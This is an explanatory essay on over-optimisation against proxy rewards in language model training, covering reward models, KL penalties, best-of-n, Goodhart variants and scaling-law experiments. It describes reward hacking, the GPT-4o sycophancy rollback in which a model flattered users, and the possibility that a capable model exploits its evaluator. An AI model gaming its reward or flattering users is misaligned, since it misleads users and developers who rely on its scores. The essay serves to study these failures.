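# Over-optimisation against proxy rewards in language model training, and whether such failures can be intentional

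## How language models are trained on a stand-in for what people want

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after the small number of users who tested it seemed to like it. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

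These failures arise because nobody can write a formula for "a good answer", so developers instead train a language model to score well on something they can measure. This score is the proxy reward, and the intended goal is what the training is supposed to achieve, such as answers that are true and serve the user. Up to a point the two improve together, but then the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. A good deal of experimental work bears on the technical question of how the score and the goal diverge, but whether a company can let this happen on purpose is a question about people and needs a different kind of evidence.

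### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers first train a language model on a vast body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). After this stage, the model continues a text instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, gives an example from the untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then mentioned the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar.

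To turn a pretrained model into an assistant, developers first train it on examples. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. The company had 40 contractors write the kind of answers it wanted, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. But imitation training treats every departure from the example alike, so it does not distinguish in kind between a made-up fact and a harmless synonym. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give this as one reason for adding a stage in which people judge the model's own answers.

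### Comparisons and the reward model

In that stage, the developers take a prompt, sample two or more answers from the model, and ask a labeller which is better. Comparisons suit matters of taste. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. No answer key settles which poem is better, but most readers will have a preference. The preferences are noisy. When Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

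Human judgement is also slow and expensive, and the training that follows samples answers in enormous numbers. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, name this cost as the reason for putting a machine in the labeller's place. The machine is a reward model: a language model whose last layer the developers replace, so that it puts out a single number instead of text. They fit it to the comparisons with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

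P(A preferred to B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, and r(x, A) is the reward model's score for A. The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller picks A. The function exp makes any score positive, and the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), converts the difference between the two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, it is 73%, and at two points it is 88%. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to every score would not change the predictions, and a reward of 3.2 has no meaning by itself.

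Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison they compute a loss, −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), and change the model to lower the average loss. The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points above the rejected one and about 2.13 when it scores two points below, which leads to a larger correction.

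A reward model can match human judgement fairly well overall and still be biased. On summaries of news articles, which were not in its training data, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as labellers agreed with one another. But it overrated length. The researchers had people make small edits that improved summaries. When these edits also shortened the text, human evaluators preferred the edited version in 76.4% of cases, while the reward model scored it higher in only 62.6%. Such a bias is hard to detect from average agreement on ordinary summaries, but it becomes important when a training procedure searches for whatever scores well.

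Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and the researchers who instructed them, rather than to human values in any broader sense.

### Raising the score without straying too far

With a reward model in hand, the developers turn to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to be made as large as possible is

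E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over possible answers y to a prompt x, and π₀ is the model before this stage. E(r(x, y)) is the expected reward, which is the average score when prompts come from the training set and answers come from π. The second term penalises π for moving away from π₀, and the developers choose the number β to set how strong this penalty is.

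KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the movement:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

The sum runs over all answers y, and in training the developers average it over prompts. Suppose a user asks whether a business plan is sound, and the starting model has only two possible answers, praise and criticism, each with probability 0.5. If training leaves the model unchanged, the divergence is 0. If training raises the probability of praise to 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the model always praises, the divergence is 0.69. If the starting model had praised only one plan in a hundred, the divergence for constant praise would be 4.6, because KL divergence grows steeply when the new model often gives answers that the starting model rarely gave. Engineers often loosely call it "KL distance",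 although its value changes if the two models are swapped.

Now suppose the reward model gives praise 2 points and criticism 1, regardless of the business plan's quality, and β is 0.5. The unchanged model gets 1.5. The model that praises nine times in ten gets 1.9 − 0.18, or 1.72, and the one that always praises gets 2 − 0.35, or 1.65, so the penalty stops training short of constant praise. With β at 0.1, constant praise scores higher, at 1.93 compared with 1.86.

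Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It keeps the model's answers varied, and it keeps them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to score, because its scores for other text are extrapolations.

Developers can also use a reward model without any further training, by best-of-n sampling. They draw n answers to the same prompt, score them all, and keep the one with the highest reward. In a worked example of Lambert's, four answers to one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the user would see the first. This selection changes the distribution of answers that users see. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the new distribution's divergence from the original as log n − (n − 1)/n. The divergence grows slowly, from about 0.64 for n = 4 to about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Researchers like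 the method for experiments because they can adjust the optimisation pressure by changing n.

Learning from human preferences is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes other stages that reward a model for results a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. OpenAI says that its reward signals for ChatGPT come from a variety of sources, and that in choosing them it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. A weighted mixture of such signals is still a proxy for what people want, and someone has to choose the weights.

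### What counts as over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues use over-optimisation to mean optimising so much against a learned model of the objective that it eventually hinders the true objective. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, while real quality improves only at first and then often begins to fall. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier seen this pattern with human judges. They trained a range of summarisers against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the output with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' ratings fell below what the reward model predicted, and under the heaviest optimisation, higher rewards went with worse summaries.

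In over-optimisation, answers first get better by the true objective and then get worse, whereas a reward that was wrong from the start makes them worse throughout. If a company rewards long answers and its users want short ones, the users lose from the first step of training, so there is no peak at which the company could have stopped. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, uses the term reward misspecification whenever a proxy fails to rank answers as the true objective would. By that standard practically every reward model is misspecified somewhere, and over-optimisation can happen when training favours answers that the proxy ranks wrongly. Stopping earlier would have helped against over-optimisation, but a reward that was wrong from the start needs replacing.

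Reward hacking is narrower than over-optimisation and refers to a particular behaviour that earns reward through an error in the proxy. Lambert's examples are wordy, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score through a quirk of the reward model. The survey lists "reward overoptimization" among the synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking, and many authors use the terms interchangeably. The distinction is useful because a model can learn a hack or two before over-optimisation begins, while its answers are still improving overall.

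Over-optimisation is most likely to be confused with overfitting, partly because Stiennon and colleagues write in a caption that optimisation against their reward model "eventually overfits". In the ordinary sense, a model overfits when it memorises its training examples and then does poorly on new ones. As Lambert points out, both results come from the same measure applied to different data. When a model is over-optimised, the reward model still scores its answers to new prompts highly, and it takes a different judge to notice that they have got worse. A reward model may itself overfit the comparisons it learned from, which is one way for errors to get into the proxy.

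The economist Charles Goodhart put the general idea forward in 1975, in a discussion of British monetary policy. Central bankers had found statistical relationships involving the money supply that looked stable enough to guide policy, but the relationships broke down when the authorities tried to use them that way. Goodhart wrote that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, from a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both wordings describe the measure and leave open what happens to the goal, which might keep improving more slowly than the measure suggests, or might decline.

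### The people who set the score

Over-optimisation is surely often unintended, as it was for Goodhart's central bankers, who did not want their statistics to stop working. But people choose the reward signals. OpenAI writes that the set of reward signals and their relative weighting shape the model's behaviour after training, and its employees decide on both. They also decide when to stop training, which tests a new model has to pass, and whether to release it if the test results conflict. For each decision, we can ask what the people who made it knew about the likely result, and whether they wanted it.

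Whether such failures can be intentional may depend on which goal one has in mind. Suppose a company says it wants truthful answers but actually wants people to come back every day. A flattering model that brings them back fails the users and the company's stated goal, but achieves the company's actual one. "Intentional" here therefore describes the company and the people who act for it, not the model, which may flatter users in the same way whether its developers wanted the flattery or never noticed it.

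## Why pushing a proxy too far can lower the real goal

Every reward model scores some answers wrongly, but training against one still usually improves a language model. Errors in the proxy alone therefore cannot explain over-optimisation. The outcome depends on which answers the reward model scores wrongly and how strongly training pushes the language model towards high scores. In the mathematics below, "true quality" means how well an answer meets the developers' intended goal.

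### Four ways a proxy and a goal come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort the failures by mechanism in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They consider the general case in which someone has a goal, can observe only a proxy for it, and selects whatever scores well on the proxy.

Regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, is the mildest of their four variants, and they think it unavoidable. An answer with a very high score is probably good, but lucky noise has probably also raised its score, so its quality tends to fall short of its score. Suppose a developer samples a hundred poems about a goldfish and keeps the one with the top score. That poem is likely to be good, but its wording is also likely to suit the reward model's quirks. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare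 this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has typically overestimated the item's value.

Extremal Goodhart arises when optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The developer may have learned a simplified relationship that is roughly right for ordinary cases, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit. Suppose labellers comparing a language model's ordinary answers tend to prefer those with a sentence of encouragement, so the reward model learns to score encouragement highly. Training against that reward model could then produce answers that are almost entirely encouragement, a kind of answer no labeller has judged. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal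 Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but optimisation raises the proxy in a way that does not improve the goal. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then makes answers longer without making them better. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports a similar case in a production system. A change to the system's prompt led it to adopt vocabulary that an automated judge scored highly. The pass rate for its explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while its precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

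Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. For example, if a company trains on users' thumbs up, a marketing firm could organise thumbs up for answers that mention its products. The model itself could in principle be the adversary. Gao and colleagues did not expect this in their experiments, because their models were too weak for such strategies, but they warn that their results may not hold for models capable of them. But a model can also exploit a reward model's errors without any strategy. Wahi points out that the optimiser does not have to represent the evaluator's weakness, because retaining high-scoring outputs can be enough to make the errors common.

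Manheim and Garrabrant say that the variants often occur together. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be much use and that "regressional" does not seem to be what the original law was about. Arithmetic gives some support to the second objection, because the simplest kind of noise never makes the selected answers worse.

### Error without decline

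Wahi considers a proxy that equals true quality plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n sampling picks the same answer as it would with a perfect judge.

Now let the proxy M equal true quality G plus an error X, where G and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). If the errors average zero and μ is average quality, then the expected quality of an answer with score m is

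E(G | M = m) = μ + (var(G) / (var(G) + var(X))) · (m − μ)

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores due to real differences in quality. When quality and error have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so an answer that scores four points above average is, on average, two points above average in quality. If the error's variance were three times that of quality, the fraction would be one quarter, and the same answer would be, on average, one point above average in quality.

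Suppose quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, and the developer uses best-of-n. With n = 4, the chosen answer scores about 1.46 above average, and its true quality is about 0.73 above average. With n = 1,000, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. A perfect judge choosing among 1,000 answers would have gained 3.24. The gap between score and quality has tripled, but quality has kept rising, so a widening gap doesn't by itself show over-optimisation. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes the result of normally distributed error as only "a very weak Goodhart's law."

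Whether the errors are independent of quality matters more here than the bell curve. If they are independent, selecting high scores, whether with a threshold or by best-of-n, can fail to raise average quality but cannot lower it, because a better answer scores higher than a worse one with the same error.

### When extreme scores are mostly error

Pushing a proxy too far can lower the real goal when the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t above zero. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while financial returns are a familiar heavy-tailed example. If the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is enormous, the most likely reason is that one of them is enormous and the other is ordinary.

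Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a proxy whose error is heavy-tailed (strictly, they need a slightly stronger property) and independent of true quality, which has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the developer demands ever higher scores, the expected quality of the answers that qualify returns to the average for all answers, because nearly every answer at the very top is an ordinary one with a very large error. They call this failure to improve quality catastrophic Goodhart. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, score and quality are even negatively correlated among the top scores if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

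Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty may not prevent over-optimisation when rewards are heavy-tailed. For any target score and any positive limit on the KL divergence, however small, some policy (a distribution over answers) exceeds the target and stays within the limit.

Suppose scores follow a power law, with one in a million of the starting model's answers scoring above 100 and one in a trillion scoring above 10,000. A policy that gives answers from the first group one time in a hundred raises its average score by at least a point, with a divergence of about 0.08 nats. A policy that gives answers from the second group one time in ten thousand gains at least as much, with a divergence of about 0.002 nats. By going further into the tail, the policy can gain the same reward with almost no divergence. If the score's tail were light, with a share e^(−x) of answers scoring above x, each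 of these policies would require a divergence of between 0.9 and 1 nat, and going further out would not reduce it. If true quality is light-tailed, its average can hardly change when the divergence is close to zero, so the trained model ends up with a very high score but roughly the quality it started with.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing. They also note that the problem can't occur if the reward is bounded or light-tailed. Finally, they prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the best policy under a KL penalty reaches any level of quality as the penalty weakens.

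They then tested whether the errors of real reward models are light-tailed or heavy-tailed. They scored random strings of tokens with two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting. A policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would diverge from the original model by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot rule out a heavier tail. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

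Gao and colleagues nevertheless measured real declines, which light-tailed independent error should not produce. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent of quality. Their example shows how little dependence is needed. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Scores are exact for answers more than one standard deviation from the average, but scores for the middling answers have an error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average out to zero at every level of quality. But extreme scores come almost entirely from middling answers, so the expected quality of the top scorers stays limited however high the developer sets the cutoff.

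### A decline in three answers

One bad answer with a high proxy score is enough to make quality drop below its starting level. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example with three answers to a prompt, A, B and C, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy score is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature favoured in the preference data, which could be flattery. C has by far the most of this feature, and the scores are 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C.

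Gans's starting model gives A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time. The calculation below instead uses 50%, 49% and 1%. This choice is arbitrary, and it makes C rarer and delays its success. At these frequencies, the correlation between score and true quality is 0.94 before training, so the proxy looks excellent.

The policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence has an exact form:

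π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Each answer's new frequency is its starting frequency times exp(score/β), rescaled so that all the frequencies add up to one. (Gans writes λ for β.) A smaller β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation.

| β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean proxy score | Mean true quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.552 | 0.75 | 0 |
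| 0.1 | 79% | 19% | 2% | 0.594 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| 0.03 | 95% | 1% | 4% | 0.620 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 87% | 0% | 13% | 0.623 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 0.002 | 0.2% | 0% | 99.8% | 0.640 | 0.40 | 4.58 |

The proxy score rises with every row of the table, while true quality rises to about 0.88 and then falls to 0.40, well below its starting value. Light optimisation mainly favours A over B, because the gap between their proxy scores is large. At β = 0.1, A's lead of 0.14 over B multiplies its frequency relative to B by exp(1.4), or about 4, while C's lead of 0.02 over A multiplies its frequency relative to A by only 1.2. At β = 0.002, the same lead of 0.02 multiplies C's frequency relative to A by exp(10), or about 22,000, which is more than enough to overcome C's disadvantage of fifty to one.

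The damage comes from a large error that raises the score of a bad answer. This could not have happened if the error had been independent of quality. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the error factor would have raised good and bad answers alike, and the quality factor would still have favoured the good ones.

The turning point is also easy to miss. A developer who tested only the models at β = 0.1 and β = 0.01 would measure quality at 0.83 and 0.84 and might conclude that more optimisation was still helping slightly, even though quality had already begun to fall.

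### The shapes the curve can take

Khalaf and colleagues describe four patterns in how true quality can change under methods such as best-of-n. It can rise and then fall, improve throughout, get worse from the start, or get worse and then improve, which they call "reward grokking". In the rise-and-fall case, the "hacking threshold" is their name for the point after which quality declines while the proxy score and the divergence keep rising.

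In best-of-n, the shape of the curve depends on how true quality varies along the ranking by proxy score, because the chosen answer comes from higher in that ranking as n grows. Its expected position is n/(n + 1) of the way up, which is the 80th percentile for n = 4 and the 99.9th for n = 1,000. If the top 1% of answers are bad and the next half are good, as in Gans's example with the altered frequencies, mean quality peaks at 0.87 with n = 5 and falls to 0.58 by n = 100.

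In their abstract, Khalaf and colleagues call the rise and fall "an inevitable property" of a broad class of these methods. Their theorem is weaker. It states that the curve either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. Even this seems too strong, because they allow true quality to vary with the proxy score in any bounded way. A counterexample adds a fourth answer, D, to the three above. D turns up once in a million samples and has the highest proxy score and perfect true quality. Mean quality under best-of-n then rises to 0.87, falls to about 0.40 at n = 1,000, and climbs towards 1 as n passes a million and D starts to appear. It is reasonable to expect a single peak when quality has one peak along the ranking, but developers can check this only where they can measure quality.

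### When a proxy cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) examine when a proxy can be optimised without any risk of lowering the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the expected proxy reward may leave the expected true reward unchanged but can never lower it.

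They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because a higher proxy reward never means fewer clean rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot would clean the attic alone rather than the other two rooms. Rewarding all three rooms equally is safe if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, equal rewards favour cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, over cleaning the kitchen.

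The robot either cleans each room or does not, so it has eight policies. A language model instead assigns a probability to each possible answer, and training can adjust these probabilities continuously. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all such random policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and therefore ranks all policies equally.

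Ranking models correctly by their average quality is a much harder standard for a proxy to meet than ranking individual answers correctly. Suppose three answers have true quality 2, 1 and 0, and proxy scores 2, 1.5 and 0, so the proxy ranks them correctly. A model that always gives the middle answer has an average proxy score of 1.5 and true quality of 1. A model that gives the best answer 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time averages 1.1 on both measures. The first model gets the higher proxy score even though it is worse on average. A proxy that equals true quality plus a constant would meet the standard, but almost no learned reward model could.

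A proxy can fail this definition without causing harm in training, because the definition covers any pair of policies, including pairs that no training run would ever visit. In the last example, best-of-n with the perfect ranking would only ever improve the answers. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the breadth of the definition makes their conclusions conservative. They also prove that useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies, though this helps little if nobody knows in advance which policies training will pass through.

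Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the starting policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the starting policy. Gans's example meets this definition despite its correlation of 0.94, because the policy that maximises the proxy always gives answer C.

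### What the theory leaves to measurement

The mathematics gives a developer good reason to expect scores to overstate quality after optimisation, and quality is likely to decline once the highest scores go disproportionately to bad answers. Whether that happens depends on the particular reward model and the answers that the particular language model can produce. A high correlation between score and quality before training does not rule it out, because the highest-scoring answers may be too rare to affect the correlation. A small KL divergence from the starting model does not rule it out either. Wahi notes that a small change may be enough to concentrate on an exploit close to the starting model, while a large change may lead to answers that the proxy still scores accurately.

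Developers also can't find the peak from theory alone. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the best amount of optimisation for methods such as best-of-n, but it needs true scores as well as proxy scores, and developers use a proxy because they lack true scores. Experimenters get around this by using a stronger fixed scorer, called the gold reward, in place of the true scores.

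## How the decline has been measured, and what limits it

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive because the developer needs fresh judgements at many points along a training run, and the model differs only slightly between neighbouring points. If people prefer one model's answers 52% of the time, it takes about 2,400 comparisons just to bring the margin of error down to two percentage points. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this cost by using a model in place of human judges.

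### A model in place of the labellers

OpenAI had already trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on human comparisons for InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues treated this model's scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They sampled 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model and used the gold model to mark the better answer in each pair. They kept 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

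For most experiments, the researchers then took a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human-written demonstrations, and optimised its answers against each proxy, once with best-of-n sampling and once with reinforcement learning. The gold model scored the results but did not influence the optimisation. The researchers shifted all scores so the starting model averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one.

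Averaged over many questions, the gold score rose, peaked and then declined while the proxy score kept rising. Scores on individual questions were less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters selected "A sponge" from ten samples. From a hundred samples, it selected an answer about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, and the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000 samples, it selected an answer about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

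### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that the averages followed simple formulas. They write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model, and R for the average gold score:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Gao and colleagues fit the constants α and β to the data for each proxy. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty, which is also written β.) Roughly, α is the early gain from optimisation and β is the strength of the effect that later turns the gain into a loss. The researchers found the formulas by trying different curves, not by deriving them from a theory. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the starting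 point, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried did not work better overall.

For best-of-n, the slope of R is α − 2βd, so R peaks at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence.

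Gao and colleagues plot their constants but don't give the values, so the example below uses illustrative ones, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The peak is then at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 147.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
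| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples, and choosing among 60,000 answers is hardly better than choosing among four. The curve is also flat near its peak, so a developer who compared only n = 16 with n = 1,000 would again miss it.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, again purely for illustration, the peak is at d = 4.06, a divergence of about 16 nats, with a gold score of 1.01. Because the peak's position depends exponentially on α/β, small errors in the constants can shift it substantially. If β were 0.225, the peak would be at about 28 nats. A developer who estimated the constants from the early part of a run could easily misjudge when to stop.

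### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models did better when the language model and the number of comparisons were held constant. Both best-of-n constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell as the proxies grew. Gao and colleagues think that β mostly reflects extremal Goodhart, which would mean that larger reward models make fewer serious mistakes about answers unlike those in their training data.

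More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size hardly did better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655.

The size of the language model had little effect on over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A model with 6 billion parameters started from better answers than the 1.2-billion model and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They tested only these two sizes, and both are small by current standards.

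The researchers also found that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning produced much more divergence for the same improvement, and much more before the decline began. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A divergence limit that suits one method may therefore be too loose or too strict for another.

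The main limitation is that the gold reward is itself a model. It scored the pothole above the sponge, the answer most people would give to the riddle. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot capture a second source of over-optimisation, the mismatch between the labels and what people really want. For instance, labellers may choose an answer that only appears good. The gold and proxy models also came from the same GPT-3 family, and the researchers note that reward models tend to be correlated. If the gold model shares some of a proxy's errors, it will not penalise answers that exploit them, and the real decline will be worse than the measured one.

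There is some evidence of this decline outside this artificial setting. Stiennon and colleagues had already found a decline with human judges, though with far fewer points on the curve. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, Lambert describes the same pattern in practice, where training runs often look healthy because the reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

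A developer might hope to avoid the problem by not training a reward model at all. The best-known way of doing this is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It takes the exact formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β and solves it for the reward, which gives β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, so the loss for a comparison in which the labeller chose A over B becomes

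−log σ(β log(π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)))

The reward has disappeared from this formula, and the developer can train the language model on the comparisons directly.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven penalty weights each, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Under all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. Runs with a weak penalty often did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained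 with IPO.

The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than it is for either formula.

DPO can fail because the comparisons cover few of the possible answers. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three answers. Two labellers disagree about which of the first two answers is better, and nobody judges the third. The loss depends only on how likely the model is to give the first answer relative to the second, so a model that almost always gives the third can have the same loss as one that gives each of the first two half the time.

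They also checked whether a developer could detect the decline from statistics available during training. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy with which the model's implied reward ranked the comparisons had little or no relation to its win rate. For IPO the relation was weak, and it disappeared among models of the same size. A lower training loss did not reliably mean better summaries either. GPT-4 judged the summaries in place of human readers, so these win rates have the same basic limitation as a gold reward.

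### The slow return on more data

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the gain in gold reward grows roughly in proportion to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Raising K therefore helps until it reaches log M, after which the comparisons contain too little information to make further optimisation worthwhile.

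The logarithm comes from a selection problem. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, the best of N random answers is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average when N is large. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers, so no method of learning from the comparisons can do better than finding the best of those 2M.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then selected among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while M explained only 57.1%. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy alone can't establish the exact formula. For the two larger proxies, the square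 root fit better by a statistically significant margin when the labels were free of noise. With noisy labels, the fits were somewhat worse, and log M fit very slightly better than its square root for the smallest proxy.

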